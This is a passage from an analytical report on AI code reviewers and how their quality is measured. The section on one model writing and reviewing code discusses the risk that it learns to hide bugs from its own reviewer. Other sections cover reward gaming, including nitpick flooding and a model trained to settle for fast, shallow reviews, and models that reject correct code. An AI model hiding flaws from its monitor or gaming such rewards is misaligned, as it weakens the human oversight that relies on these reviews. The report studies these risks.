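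By October 2025 the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 pull requests a day outside OpenAI. Inside the company, where it reviews every pull request, authors address 52.7% of its comments with a code change. More than 80% of reactions to its comments are positive, but that is weak evidence of quality if few people react. At Atlassian, engineers rarely clicked the thumbs-up or thumbs-down buttons, and those who did may not have been typical.

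### When the same model writes and reviews

OpenAI uses the same underlying model to write code and to review it. This creates a risk that the model could learn to write bugs that its own review doesn't catch, which would be gaming by the code's author rather than by the reviewer.

Keeping the training-time checker separate from the shipped reviewer reduces one source of that risk. If one system did both jobs, the code-writing model would be trained to satisfy the same reviewer that later has to catch its mistakes. The over-sensitive checks OpenAI runs while training a model to write code can also use extra information about the task to enforce the instructions exactly, while the shipped reviewer has to infer a programmer's intent from an incomplete description. Separation doesn't remove the problem entirely, because the writer and the reviewer still share a model and may miss the same mistakes.

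Trębacz and colleagues say there is no direct way to measure whether a model avoids its own checks, so they compare how often the reviewer raises actionable issues on code by Codex and on code by people. The reviewer comments on 36% of pull requests written entirely by Codex. Authors change the code in response to 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on human-written pull requests. They conclude that the reviewer is similarly effective on both and that using the same model to write and review code isn't meaningfully weakening oversight.

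These numbers can't show whether Codex hides its bugs from the reviewer. A model that hid its bugs well would get fewer comments, but authors might act on the remaining comments as often as before. The share of pull requests that get comments is therefore more informative than the share of comments that authors act on, but OpenAI gives it only for Codex's code. Even with a figure for other code, a lower share for Codex could mean that it writes fewer bugs rather than that it hides them.

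In another experiment, OpenAI took problems that an earlier AI reviewer had found and people had confirmed, and measured how many the newer reviewer caught with different amounts of computation. The newer reviewer consistently caught a larger share of the problems in human-written code than in model-written code, and its performance on model-written code dropped faster as computation decreased. OpenAI suggests that the two kinds of code may differ in how hard they are to verify. Blind spots shared by the reviewer and the model that wrote the code could also contribute, but the test can't fully measure them because it includes only problems that an AI reviewer had already found.

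### Atlassian's comment ranker

*RovoDev Code Reviewer* (Tantithamthavorn, Zou and colleagues, 2026) describes Atlassian's system for reviewing code. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a general-purpose model from Anthropic, drafts comments from the diff, the pull request's description and the linked task. Atlassian does not fine-tune this model, partly to avoid training on customers' code. GPT-4o mini removes drafts that don't fit the change. A classifier called the comment ranker then estimates how likely each remaining comment is to lead to a code change, and the system posts those that score above a threshold.

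Atlassian trained the ranker on about 53,000 comments that its reviewer had posted on the company's own projects. A comment counted as a success if the code's author later changed the commented line. The ranker is a version of ModernBERT, a small open language model. Atlassian chose its threshold by comparing settings on live pull requests.

The ranker reads the comment but not the code, so it can't check whether the comment is true. "This cache expects milliseconds" would get the same score whether the cache takes milliseconds or seconds. The ranker can usefully learn that programmers ignore vague remarks and act on specific ones, but a specific false alarm will look much like a real bug report. Its training labels are also imperfect. An unrelated edit to the commented line counts as a success, and a warning about the renaming bug, posted on the new cache code, would count as a failure if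 the programmer fixed the bug in the renaming function.

With the ranker, the resolution rate reached 40–45%, close to the 45% Atlassian measured for comments by its own engineers. The rate dropped from about 40% to 33% when Atlassian extended the reviewer from a limited set of repositories to all of them, and recovered after the company retrained the ranker on the larger set. It stayed about the same when Atlassian switched from GPT-4o to Claude 3.5 Sonnet to generate the comments. Atlassian takes this as a sign of robustness, but it may also mean the rate depends more on which kinds of comment get through the filter than on how well the model looks for bugs.

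Tantithamthavorn and colleagues report a rate of 38.7% for the reviewer and 44.45% for people in one week of July 2025. They also tested the system offline on 2,068 past changes, where only 4% of its comments matched a human reviewer's in both location and meaning. They say the ranker raised this share by 15 percentage points, which is hard to reconcile with a final share of 4%. The check by GPT-4o mini, the only step that compares a comment with the code, had little effect.

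Pull requests with comments from the AI reviewer had 35.6% fewer human comments than those without, and their median time to merge was 31% shorter. The comparison was not randomised, but both measures also fell after Atlassian introduced the reviewer widely. The study presents the fall in human comments as a lighter workload. However, people would also write fewer comments if they trusted the AI reviewer and looked less carefully, and the study doesn't count the bugs that either kind of reviewer missed.

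In March 2026, Atlassian tested giving the reviewer diffs and review comments from similar past pull requests. *Code Reviewer already knew the rules. We gave it history* reports that the resolution rate was 31.92% in 7,777 ordinary runs and 41.90% in 875 runs with this history. With history, the reviewer made slightly fewer comments per run (2.11 instead of 2.28), but resolved comments rose from about 0.73 to 0.88 per run. This is evidence against nitpick flooding as the cause of the higher rate. But similar past work is available for only a minority of changes. If the 875 runs include only those changes and the ordinary runs include every kind, some of the difference may come from the changes themselves.

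One of Atlassian's examples shows how nitpicks contribute to the rate. On a change to sensor software, the reviewer made three comments, one about an incorrect type and two about inconsistent spacing. The developer resolved all three, and each counts equally.

### Are unresolved comments false alarms?

Developers leave many review comments unresolved for reasons other than a mistake by the reviewer. Zhao writes that developers resolved 52% of the bugs Bugbot reported at launch, "indicating the rest were false positives". By the same reasoning, more than half of the comments that Atlassian's engineers write for each other would be false alarms. The comparison is loose because Atlassian measured resolution differently and human comments include questions that need no edit.

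Atlassian's *What is Rovo Dev Code Reviews?* gives one such reason. Pull request authors resolved 36–43% of the AI reviewer's comments about readability, bugs and maintainability. They were less likely to resolve design comments in the same pull request, because those often need broader changes or more discussion. Trębacz also mentioned in her talk that some authors put a comment aside to deal with later.

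The renaming bug could easily be misclassified this way. If Bugbot had reported it, the catalogue programmer might have agreed, merged her change and fixed the other function in a separate pull request the next day. The judge would have recorded the bug as unresolved, and Cursor would have inferred that the report was a false alarm.

Suppose 12 of the 48 unresolved reports in every 100 were real bugs of this kind. Bugbot's precision would then be 64%, not 52%. If Cursor stopped Bugbot from reporting those 12, the resolution rate would rise from 52% to 59%, but the product would be worse. Cursor could have estimated how many there really were when it asked authors to check the judge's decisions, by also asking whether the unresolved reports were correct. Kaplan doesn't report any answers to that question.

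### Comparing rates across products

The companies' rates measure different things:

| Reviewer | What counts as resolved | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Bugbot | An AI judge finds the bug fixed in the merged code | 52% to 78% |
| Codex | The author addresses the comment with a code change | 52.7% |
| Atlassian, comment ranker | The author later changes the commented line | 33% to 45% |
| Atlassian, March 2026 test | The author acts on the comment with a code change | 32% to 42% |

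Cursor published its own comparison, in which an AI judge applied the same definition to several products on public repositories. Bugbot came first with 78.13%, followed by Greptile with 63.49%, CodeRabbit with 48.96%, GitHub Copilot with 46.69%, Codex with 45.07% and Google's Gemini Code Assist with 30.93%. The samples ranged from about 11,000 to 50,000 pull requests per product.

But the products reviewed different projects, and Atlassian's rate moved by about seven points just because its reviewer started working on more repositories within one company. Zhao also doesn't report how many comments each product made, so a reviewer with a low rate could be finding more bugs while also raising more false alarms. Cursor had spent nine months choosing versions of Bugbot by this measure, so Bugbot would probably lead on it even if it found no more of the bugs that matter than the other products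 did.

Counting resolved bugs per review helps, but the count depends on how many bugs there are to find. If the average pull request had contained one bug in July 2025 and two in January 2026, because coding agents had started to write larger changes, Bugbot's increase from 0.21 to 0.49 resolved bugs per run would mean that the share of bugs caught rose only from 21% to about 25%. Reviewers do report more issues on larger changes. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* says its reviewer averages 7.5 issues on pull requests of more than 1,000 lines and 0.5 on those under 50 lines.

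Anthropic instead measures quality by the share of findings that its engineers mark as incorrect, which is below 1%. This measure counts a finding as correct unless an engineer marks it, whereas Cursor infers that developers reject the findings they don't act on. If engineers marked only one in ten false alarms, a rate just under 1% would mean that nearly 10% of findings were wrong. Anthropic also reports that the share of its pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%. The reviewer could have caused that rise by finding more bugs or simply by commenting more.

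### When an agent applies the fix

Using a resolution rate to judge comments assumes that acting on a comment takes some effort, so authors do it only when they agree. Automatic fixes weaken this assumption by reducing that effort. *Closing the code review loop with Bugbot Autofix* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a feature that starts a coding agent to fix problems Bugbot has found. The agent works in its own virtual machine, tests the software and proposes a fix, which the author can merge into the pull request.

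Kaplan defines the resolution rate as the share of bugs that users resolve before merging, and doesn't say whether it includes automatic fixes. A judge that looks for the bug in the final code would presumably count them. If developers resolve 70 of 100 reported bugs themselves and accept automatic fixes for six more, counting those fixes raises the rate from 70% to 76% without any change in the reviewer. The published rate rose by the same six points between January and February 2026, when Cursor was introducing automatic fixes. Bugbot may also have improved in that time, and the published figures don't separate the two effects.

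Some of this increase would be genuine, because agents would fix bugs that authors agree are real but have no time to fix. But authors may also accept a fix for a false alarm because merging it is easier than investigating, and this raises the rate as much as fixing a real bug.

Authors merge just over 35% of Autofix's changes, so they turn down or replace most of them. At OpenAI, where Codex often helps authors address its own reviewer's comments, authors acted on a smaller share of comments when Codex had written the code. The share would probably be larger if agents were simply obeying the reviewer, although a person may still decide which comments Codex should address.

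The resolution rate is least informative when an agent writes the code, receives the comments and decides what to change. If that agent is as willing to edit as the ones Jiang and colleagues tested, the rate will mostly measure how readily one model follows another's suggestions. Reporting separate rates for fixes by people and by agents would reveal some of this effect. A test that fails before the fix and passes after it would also help, because an agent could hardly write one for a bug that doesn't exist.

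### A reward from later bug fixes

A reviewer can also train on bugs that a project fixed later, so that training accounts for the bugs it misses. *Introducing SWE-Check* (Feng, Ling and colleagues, 2026) describes the reward used to train one model and the failures that came up. The model, built by Cognition and Applied Compute, looks for bugs in a programmer's current diff inside the code editor Windsurf.

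Each training example starts from a past change and the bugs that later pull requests traced back to it. In one, from an open-source project called Goose, the program held a lock while calling a function that might need the same lock, so it could hang forever. The model receives the repository as it was at the time and has to report the bug and propose a fix. An AI judge compares its reports with the known bugs, which gives a precision $P$ and a recall $R$ for that change, and the reward is

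$$\tfrac{1}{2}P + R$$

If a change has no known bug and the model reports none, $P$ and $R$ are both set to 1. If the model reports a bug on such a change, or reports nothing on a change with a known bug, both are 0. When there is no known bug, the model therefore earns 1.5 points for reporting nothing and 0 for a false alarm. When there is one known bug, it earns 1.5 for reporting only that bug, 1.25 for adding a false alarm, and 0 for reporting nothing. Unlike a resolution rate, this reward penalises a model for saying nothing about a known bug. It also penalises a model for reporting a real bug that nobody ever fixed.

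The halved weight on precision looks odd, because the team wanted to favour precision. An early version aimed for the highest F1 score and flagged many harmless diffs when employees tried it. The team then switched to a more general score,

$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)PR}{\beta^2P + R}$$

with $\beta = 0.5$, which values precision more than F1 does ($\beta = 1$). This score applies to precision and recall averaged over all changes, and averaging the scores of individual changes gives a different result. So the team replaced it with a straight-line approximation around the model's starting performance, which does average correctly.

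The weights in that approximation depend on the model's initial precision and recall. If they are the slopes of $F_\beta$, the weight on precision relative to recall is $R^2/(\beta^2P^2)$, and a ratio of one half means that the model's recall began at about 35% of its precision. From the same starting point, F1 would have given precision only an eighth of recall's weight. The switch from F1 therefore quadrupled precision's weight relative to recall's, but recall still had the larger weight because it started lower.

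The team added a penalty for slow reviews to the reward, based on how long employees waited before switching away from an early version. The post reports that when the team trained for bug-finding and speed together from the start, the model tended to settle for fast, shallow reviews that met the time target but missed real bugs. It doesn't say how many bugs the model missed. Training for bug-finding first, and adding the penalty only in a shorter second phase, worked better. Even then, performance held up at first but declined more noticeably as reviews got faster.

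Employees' complaints also revealed a cause of false alarms that changing the reward might not have fixed. One version of the model had no efficient tool for looking up a variable's definition, so it kept reporting bugs that the definition would have ruled out, much like the crash warning in the catalogue review. The team added tools for finding definitions and references, then trained the model again.

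On held-out bugs collected in the same way as the training data, the final model matched Claude Opus 4.6's F1 score after starting 0.09 behind. On bugs from Cognition's own code, which the team had kept out of training entirely, the gap shrank from 0.49 to 0.29.

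## Studies of how developers respond to AI reviews

A company that tunes its reviewer on developers' responses assumes that developers mostly act on good comments and ignore bad ones. The companies' resolution rates can't test this assumption, because they don't include a separate judgement of whether each comment was good. Researchers have studied it by tracking what happened to AI comments on public projects, surveying developers and, in one case, running a controlled experiment. None of these researchers trained a reviewer on the responses, so their studies can't measure gaming. The studies can show how well a developer's response reflects the value of a comment, which limits how good a reward the response could be.

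### Threads marked as resolved

Each review comment on GitHub opens a thread that people working on the project can mark as resolved. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) recorded how often they did so for 54,713 comments by three AI reviewers in 341 Python projects. The study is observational, so it shows which comments developers resolved but not why.

| Reviewer | Comments | Threads marked as resolved |
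|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 45,668 | 72.9% |
| Cursor | 6,778 | 67.2% |
| Codex | 2,267 | 54.8% |

In Cursor's comparison, where an AI judge looked for fixes in the merged code, Cursor's reviewer had a rate of 78% and Copilot had 47%. In the study discussed here, Copilot comes out ahead. The two comparisons cover different projects, so the different definitions of the rate may explain only part of the reversal.

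A language model sorted the comments by subject. Functional comments concern problems with what the code does, such as a missing check or a wrong calculation. Maintainability comments, which the paper calls "evolvability" comments, concern documentation, naming, structure and anything else that affects how easy the code is to read and change. For this part of the study, the researchers left out threads that an AI agent had resolved and also counted a comment as accepted if a developer wrote that they had dealt with it. Their counts imply that developers accepted about 74% of maintainability comments and 67% of functional ones.

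Cursor and Codex comment mostly on functional problems, which explains only part of why their overall rates are lower. Even if all their comments had been functional, developers would have accepted only about 68% of Copilot's functional comments. The paper also reports 88% as the resolution rate for Cursor's and Codex's comments on functional defects, but that figure is the share of each product's resolved comments that reported such defects.

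The strongest predictor of acceptance was whether a comment included an edit that the developer could apply directly. Developers accepted 75.5% of comments with such an edit and 64.6% of those without. Longer comments were accepted slightly less often, and a language model's scores for clarity, relevance and conciseness made little difference. A statistical model that combined these features still predicted acceptance poorly. Given one comment that was accepted and one that was not, it would score the accepted one higher about 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

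If these clicks were the reward, a reviewer could gain by attaching an edit wherever possible and preferring problems with short fixes, which might favour easy bugs. The fix for the catalogue's renaming bug, for example, belonged in a function outside the diff, so it would have been hard to offer as a one-click edit. The study did not measure how serious or difficult the problems were, so this possible bias towards easy bugs is inferred from the predictors. The small group of comments that gave no explanation were accepted even more often (84% of 653), and most of them concerned things like documentation, formatting and names.

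Developers left 15,652 comments unresolved, and 93% of these never got a reply. The researchers read 470 of the discussions under the comments that did. In 114 of them, the developer had accepted the advice without marking the thread as resolved. In 112, the developer said that the code was deliberately written that way, and in only 67 that the comment was incorrect. In another 25, the developer agreed with the comment but postponed the work. Cursor treated Bugbot's unresolved reports as false alarms, which would have been wrong for most comments in this sample.

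The people who resolve comments also differ in how well they can judge them. Each project's most active developers did most of the resolving on their own pull requests, but less active contributors accounted for a relatively large share of the resolved comments about functional defects. If these contributors know the code less well, their marking a comment as resolved is weaker evidence that the reported bug is real.

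### Replies to CodeRabbit

Researchers can learn more from a reply than from a click, because a reply often gives a reason. In *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?*, also an observational study, Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026) analysed 31,073 CodeRabbit comments that developers had answered in 239 public projects. They sorted 297 replies by hand and had GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model, sort the rest. One of the authors also led Atlassian's study of its own reviewer, which competes with CodeRabbit.

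They counted a comment as accepted if the developer made the change or said they would make it later, for example in another pull request. Developers accepted 36.4% of the comments. They referred 7.3% to a colleague for discussion and rejected 56.3%, for the following reasons:

| Reason for rejection | Share of rejected comments |
|---|---|
| False alarm | 43.3% |
| Deliberate compromise in the design | 23.7% |
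| Developer's own preference | 18.3% |
| Outside the scope of the pull request | 10.0% |
| Already done or already known | 4.7% |

False alarms therefore account for less than half of the rejections and about 24% of all answered comments. Where a developer rejected a suggestion because of a deliberate compromise or a preference, Lin and colleagues class the suggestion as valid but unsuited to the developer. One developer, for example, turned down a request for error handling because the code was a prototype. In 43% of the false alarms, CodeRabbit had misunderstood the code it was commenting on, so access to the rest of the repository would not have been enough to prevent those errors.

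The main weakness of the study is that developers answered only 9% of CodeRabbit's comments. Developers who disagree with a comment have more reason to reply than those who agree, who can simply fix the code. The 56.3% is therefore probably higher than the true rejection rate. The overall acceptance rate could be anywhere from 3%, if developers ignored all the comments they didn't answer, to 94%, if they accepted all of those comments.

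The instructions also required GPT-5.1 to count a reply as a rejection unless it agreed with the comment or called in another person, even if the developer was only asking CodeRabbit to clarify.

Between September 2023 and September 2025, the share of CodeRabbit's answered comments that developers accepted rose by about 12.5 percentage points, and the share of comments that were functional rose by about 17.5 points. If CodeRabbit had raised its acceptance rate through nitpick flooding, its comments would more likely have shifted towards maintainability. This is only weak evidence against flooding, because the study doesn't track how many comments CodeRabbit made per pull request.

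Lin and colleagues also trained small models to predict whether a developer would reject a comment, given the comment and the diff. Such a model could filter a reviewer's comments, or supply the predicted responses that Zhang and colleagues suggested training on. The best model identified 87% of the comments that developers rejected, and developers had rejected 68% of the comments it flagged. Its F1 score was 76%, but if developers reject 56% of comments, flagging every comment would score 72%.

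A filter using this model would delete about 72 of every 100 answered comments, including about 23 of the 44 that developers had accepted or wanted to discuss. A reviewer trained on the model's predictions would lose reward for the same comments.

### Three verdicts on one comment

The crash warning in the catalogue review was false, and the programmer said so in a reply and closed the comment without changing any code. A study would count this warning as accepted if it defined acceptance as closing the comment, but not if it required a code change.

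Suppose an AI reviewer raises a false alarm, and the developer replies that she disagrees and closes the thread without changing the code before the merge. Cynthia and colleagues would count the comment as resolved because she closed the thread. Lin and colleagues would count it as rejected because she disagreed. A judge that looks for a code change before the merge would count it as unresolved. A reviewer trained with closed threads as the reward would therefore be rewarded for the false alarm.

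A correct comment can also score well on one measure and badly on others. If the programmer had promised to fix the renaming bug in a separate pull request and left the thread open, her reply would count as acceptance, but the open thread and unchanged code would count against the comment.

The choice of definition may matter a great deal. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), another observational study, counted how many suggested edits ended up in the code. Projects adopted 16.6% of the suggestions by AI agents and 56.5% of those by people. The rate for AI agents is far below the 75.5% of comments with ready-made edits that developers accepted in the study by Cynthia and colleagues. Differences between the products and projects may also explain part of the gap.

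An adopted edit may not improve the code. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* reports that code size and complexity grew more when projects adopted AI suggestions than when they adopted human ones. Some of the extra code may be useful, such as a missing check, but a reward for adopted edits would give the same credit to needless complexity.

### Minor comments and bug reports

The two large GitHub studies differ on whether developers accept minor comments more readily than bug reports. In Cynthia and colleagues' counts, the acceptance rate is about seven percentage points higher for maintainability comments. In the CodeRabbit study, developers accepted maintainability and functional comments at almost the same rate (35.8% and 36.5%). Atlassian's own rates for maintainability and bug comments don't differ greatly either.

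Developers rejected 35% of CodeRabbit's functional comments as invalid, compared with 25% of its maintainability comments. The two types still had similar acceptance rates because developers were less likely to reject functional comments over design choices or personal preference.

None of these comparisons isolates nitpicks, because a maintainability comment can be important and a functional comment can concern a bug that hardly ever matters. The categories most likely to contain nitpicks barely appear in the CodeRabbit data, where developers accepted three of five comments on naming and five of eight on formatting. This may be because CodeRabbit rarely makes such comments, or because developers fix small things without replying.

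The real gap between acceptance rates for nitpicks and bug claims may well be smaller than in the invented example of four reviewers, where authors accepted 70% of nitpicks and 40% of the thorough reviewer's bug claims. If so, a reward based on the resolution rate would push reviewers towards minor comments less than the example suggests. A reward that counts accepted comments would still favour minor ones, because they are easier to produce.

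### Compulsory labels at Beko

*Automated Code Review In Practice* (Cihan, Haratian and colleagues, 2024) combines project records with surveys at Beko, a home appliance maker that employs some of the researchers. Beko's developers used a reviewer built from open-source software and GPT-4. The study covers 4,335 pull requests in three projects, 1,568 of which received an AI review.

Developers had to label the reviewer's comments before they could merge their code into the main codebase. "Resolved" meant they had implemented the suggestion, "Won't fix" meant the suggestion was faulty or impossible to implement, and "Closed" covered other reasons for not acting on it. Developers labelled 73.8% of 1,408 comments "Resolved" and 21.3% "Won't fix".

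This policy addresses the problem of unanswered comments, which make the CodeRabbit replies hard to interpret, but it also gives busy developers a reason to pick any label that allows the merge. Cihan and colleagues acknowledge that some developers may have chosen "Resolved" for comments they hadn't implemented. They counted only 157 commits (saved sets of changes) after reviews, compared with about 1,040 "Resolved" labels. The difference doesn't prove that the labels were wrong, because one commit can address several comments and the two counts may not cover exactly the same pull requests.

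Beko also asked authors to rate the AI reviews from zero to five, which they did for only 38 pull requests. The project with the highest average rating, 4.04, had 55% of its comments labeled "Resolved", while another project with an average of 3.00 had 90%. With so few ratings, this could be due to chance, but the results don't support the idea that developers accept more comments when they are more satisfied with the reviews.

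After three projects adopted the AI reviewer, the average time to close a pull request rose from 5 hours 52 minutes to 8 hours 20 minutes. It rose in two of them and fell by about half in the third, from just over six hours to just over three. The study had no comparison group, and the researchers note that summer holidays may have affected the results.

In the project that got faster, human reviewers' comments fell from 0.37 to 0.08 per pull request. As at Atlassian, the drop could mean less work for reviewers or less careful reading. One developer worried that reviewers would assume the bot had already reported any problems.

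Twenty-two developers answered a general survey, and 14 of them saw a minor improvement in code quality. Some complained about suggestions outside the scope of the task and false reports of mistakes. Others said the reviewer missed critical issues or posted a new round of redundant comments after every fix.

Ramesh, Bose and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Code Review Using Large Language Models at Ericsson*, surveyed eight experienced developers at Ericsson, a telecommunications company, about AI reviews of ten pieces of code. The developers praised suggestions for more meaningful variable names but objected to reviews that were irrelevant, wordy or wrong about the types of variables.

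Nine developers then used the tool for 15 days. Four said it saved them time, and only two used it regularly. These are the opinions of very few people about models from the generation of Llama 2, an early family of open models from Meta. The praise for variable names suggests that experts can value small suggestions, but it doesn't show how well the tool found bugs.

### An experiment with a perfect review

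In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) ran a controlled experiment to compare reviews of the same programs with and without AI help. They planted 48 flaws in 12 small Java and Python programs. Twenty-nine current or former professional developers wrote 72 reviews, 24 in each of three conditions.

In the first condition, developers worked alone. In the second, they started from a GPT-4 review, which they could edit or add to. In the third, they started from a review that listed every planted flaw. The researchers wrote that review, had ChatGPT rephrase it, and told the developers that an AI had produced it.

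| | Alone | GPT-4's review | Perfect review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws in the starting review (average) | – | 42% | 100% |
| Issues that developers kept from it | – | 89% | nearly all |
| Planted flaws in the final review (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Issues in the final review (average) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Time taken (median) | 37 min | 42 min | 50 min |

Developers kept 89% of the points in GPT-4's review, even though it had missed more than half of the planted flaws. The perfect review had more than twice the recall, but its acceptance rate was only about 11 percentage points higher. A reviewer rewarded for acceptance would have received almost as much reward for the poor review as for the perfect one.

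The 89% could mean that GPT-4's points were sound or that developers trusted them too readily. Showing developers some deliberately false comments would have helped distinguish these explanations, but neither this study nor the CriticGPT tests did so.

GPT-4's help added mostly minor points. Two other developers rated the issues for severity from 1 to 3. The planted flaws averaged 2.2, the additional points of developers working alone 1.8, and GPT-4's additional points 1.6. One of GPT-4's points was that a method might benefit from comments, but GPT-4 missed that a function for converting numbers to base 16 used base 8.

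Tufano and colleagues conclude that AI help led developers to report more low-severity issues but no more high-severity ones. High-severity issues here means the planted flaws, most of which were maintainability problems such as duplicated code. The two severity raters agreed only weakly, with an agreement score of 0.315, where 1 is perfect.

The experiment was too small to rule out a benefit or a harm. The estimated effect of GPT-4's review on the odds of reporting a planted flaw was almost zero, but the margin of error runs from roughly half the odds to roughly double. The differences in time were not statistically significant either, so the experiment found no time saving but doesn't establish that AI reviews slow people down.

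An AI review also influenced where developers looked. Those who started from GPT-4's reviews commented on 371 different lines in total, compared with 484 for those working alone. They also found few planted flaws that GPT-4 had not already reported. This is a problem for any reward that relies on people to catch what the AI missed, such as Zhang and colleagues' recall measure. If people look mainly at the lines the AI commented on, they will find fewer of its misses. Tufano and colleagues suggest giving reviewers the AI's comments only after they have finished their own review.

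OpenAI had more success with CriticGPT than Tufano and colleagues had with GPT-4. People working with CriticGPT wrote more comprehensive critiques than people working alone. But OpenAI had trained CriticGPT to find planted bugs, while Tufano and colleagues used GPT-4 with a one-sentence prompt and no extra training for review. GPT-4 is also now far behind the best models.

No one appears to have repeated the experiment with a newer model. As late as October 2026, *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* cited it and the Beko study as reasons not to trust AI reviews too much. A current model would probably find more of the planted flaws. Developers' willingness to accept an incomplete review may have changed less, since it depends on people as well as the model.

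### Bugs that nobody mentioned

Comparing an AI's reviews with human reviews of the same changes can reveal some bugs that developers' responses don't. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) did this for 179 GitHub pull requests. ChatGPT raised only 10% of the points that human reviewers raised. It also raised many points that they hadn't, and about 40% of these were meaningful.

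This comparison is also limited because many of the human reviewers' points were not bugs, and it does not include bugs that both ChatGPT and the humans overlooked.

Developers' responses can still help a reviewer avoid comments that waste time, especially when developers explain their reasons. A reward could penalise a comment that the developer showed to be false, give no penalty for one that clashed with a deliberate design choice, and give credit for a bug that the developer promised to fix later. The reward would still need another source of information about missed bugs, and it would depend on developers giving honest reasons and replying to more than 9% of comments.

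Researchers could test acceptance as a reward by training two copies of the same reviewer, one with developers' acceptance in its reward and one without, and giving both code with known bugs. If training on acceptance raised the acceptance rate but lowered the share of known bugs found, that would be direct evidence of gaming. None of the studies of developers' responses ran this experiment. The known bugs would have to come from a source other than those responses, such as flaws planted in the code or bugs that a project fixed later.

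## Tests with planted flaws and clean code

A tester can plant a flaw in the code and check whether the reviewer reports it, instead of waiting for bugs to surface. The tester can also include changes with no planted flaw to see how often the reviewer objects to sound code. An approval gets no feedback in daily use, so tests like these are the most direct way to detect reflexive approval.

### Ways of planting a flaw

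People can write the flaws, as OpenAI's contractors did for CriticGPT. These flaws can be subtle, but each one takes some of an expert's time.

Mechanical mutation takes much less work, because a program edits correct code according to fixed rules and records what it changed. Kumar, Bararia and Raj (2026), in *Bigger Isn't Always Better*, applied 13 such rules to eight short pieces of code. One rule swaps a comparison operator, another deletes a check for missing values, and another removes the step that cleans user input before a web page displays it. The rules can produce any number of flaws, but flaws from the same rule look much alike.

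A language model can also write the flawed version, as GPT-4o did for *Sphinx*. Flaws written this way vary more, but someone has to check that they are flaws.

Finally, a tester can restore a known vulnerability by undoing its fix. The flaw did exist in a real program, but the diff may make it easier to find. Suppose the colleague who fixed the catalogue's renaming bug added one line to clear the cached copy. Undoing that fix produces a diff that deletes the line, and the reviewer only has to ask why anyone would delete it. The original pull request had no such deletion, so the reviewer had to realise that a function outside the diff now needed an extra line.

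### Why a test needs clean changes

If every change in a test is flawed, a reviewer that rejects everything gets a perfect score. If half are flawed, a reviewer that rejects everything gets only half of its verdicts right, as does one that approves everything, though each gets a perfect score on one half of the test. Engineers at the delivery company DoorDash point out that developers' responses don't record when the reviewer was right to say nothing, so those responses can't replace the clean half.

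In an invented example, two reviewers each check 2,000 changes, of which 5% are flawed. The strict reviewer flags 70% of the flawed changes and 20% of the clean ones. The lenient reviewer flags 10% of the flawed changes and 5% of the clean ones.

| | Strict | Lenient |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed changes flagged | 70 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Clean changes flagged | 380 of 1,900 | 95 of 1,900 |
| Share of flags that are right | 16% | 10% |
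| Verdict accuracy | 79.5% | 90.8% |
| Share of approved changes that are flawed | 1.9% | 4.7% |
| Approval gap | 50 points | 5 points |

Only about 16% of the strict reviewer's flags are right, because clean changes outnumber flawed ones 19 to 1. If $w$ is the share of changes that are flawed, $d$ the share of flawed changes that the reviewer flags and $f$ the share of clean ones that it flags, then the share of its flags that are right is

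$$\frac{wd}{wd + (1-w)f}$$

On a test in which half the changes are flawed, 78% of the same reviewer's flags would be correct. Precision on such a test is therefore a poor estimate of precision in a project where flaws are rare.

The lenient reviewer has the higher verdict accuracy, but its approval barely lowers the chance that a change is flawed, from 5% before the review to 4.7% after approval.

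The approval gap in the last row, also called Youden's J, is the approval rate for clean changes minus the approval rate for flawed ones. It is zero for any reviewer whose verdicts are unrelated to the flaws, whether it approves everything, rejects everything or tosses a coin. Like the average of a reviewer's accuracy on flawed changes and its accuracy on clean ones, the gap doesn't depend on what share of the changes are flawed. A high approval rate with a small gap indicates reflexive approval.

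The most informative clean changes closely resemble the flawed ones, for example the same function with and without the bug. If most of the flawed changes in a test are to login code and most of the clean ones are to page layout, a reviewer can score well by objecting to any change to login code.

### Models that reject correct solutions

*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, published in March 2026, uses pairs of this kind. Two researchers at the University of Sydney took more than 700 small programming tasks from three public collections (HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs) and paired a correct solution to each task with a buggy one. Five models read the task and one solution, without running it, and judged whether it met the requirement. One prompt asked only for a verdict, another also asked for an explanation, and the longest asked for both, plus a corrected program if the verdict was "no".

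On MBPP, the largest collection, the models made these errors:

| Model | Correct code rejected: verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and fix | Buggy code approved: verdict only | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.9% | 74.1% | 87.9% | 3.7% | about 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 34.7% | 35.1% | 39.6% | 10.3% | 7.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 58.5% | 55.7% | 62.3% | 6.6% | 5.4% |
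| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.7% | 91.9% | 88.2% | 3.6% | 1.9% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 60.9% | 47.8% | 74.3% | 5.3% | 4.3% |

GPT-4o changed the most. The longer prompts eliminated nearly all of its 19 wrong approvals, but the longest one raised its wrong rejections from 184 to 451. Its approval gap fell from 60 points to 12. Asking only for an explanation made little difference to Gemini and made Mistral less likely to reject correct code, but every model rejected more correct MBPP solutions with the longest prompt than with the shortest.

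Wrong approvals were more common on QuixBugs, a small set of standard algorithms with one bug each. When asked only for a verdict, Mistral approved 40% of the buggy versions and Gemini 22.5%.

The researchers sorted 4,190 explanations the models gave for wrongly rejecting code. Nearly half claimed the program's logic was wrong, often without giving an input on which it would fail. Another 14% cited a requirement that the task didn't contain, 13% claimed errors at boundary values, and 12% were based on a misreading of the task. Few objected to style or speed, so the models were mostly raising false alarms rather than nitpicking.

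Both longer prompts asked for the verdict before the explanation, so writing the explanation could not help the model reach its verdict. That may be why the verdict sometimes contradicted the explanation. GPT-4o, which also judged consistency, found 61 contradictions in its own answers. In 93% of them, it had rejected a program that its explanation supported. Gemini contradicted itself 147 times, mostly by approving a program and then describing a defect in it. The results may not apply to newer models that reason at length before they answer.

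Some of the rejections may also be defensible. MBPP's task descriptions are short, and the paper acknowledges that a reference solution may follow only one of several reasonable readings.

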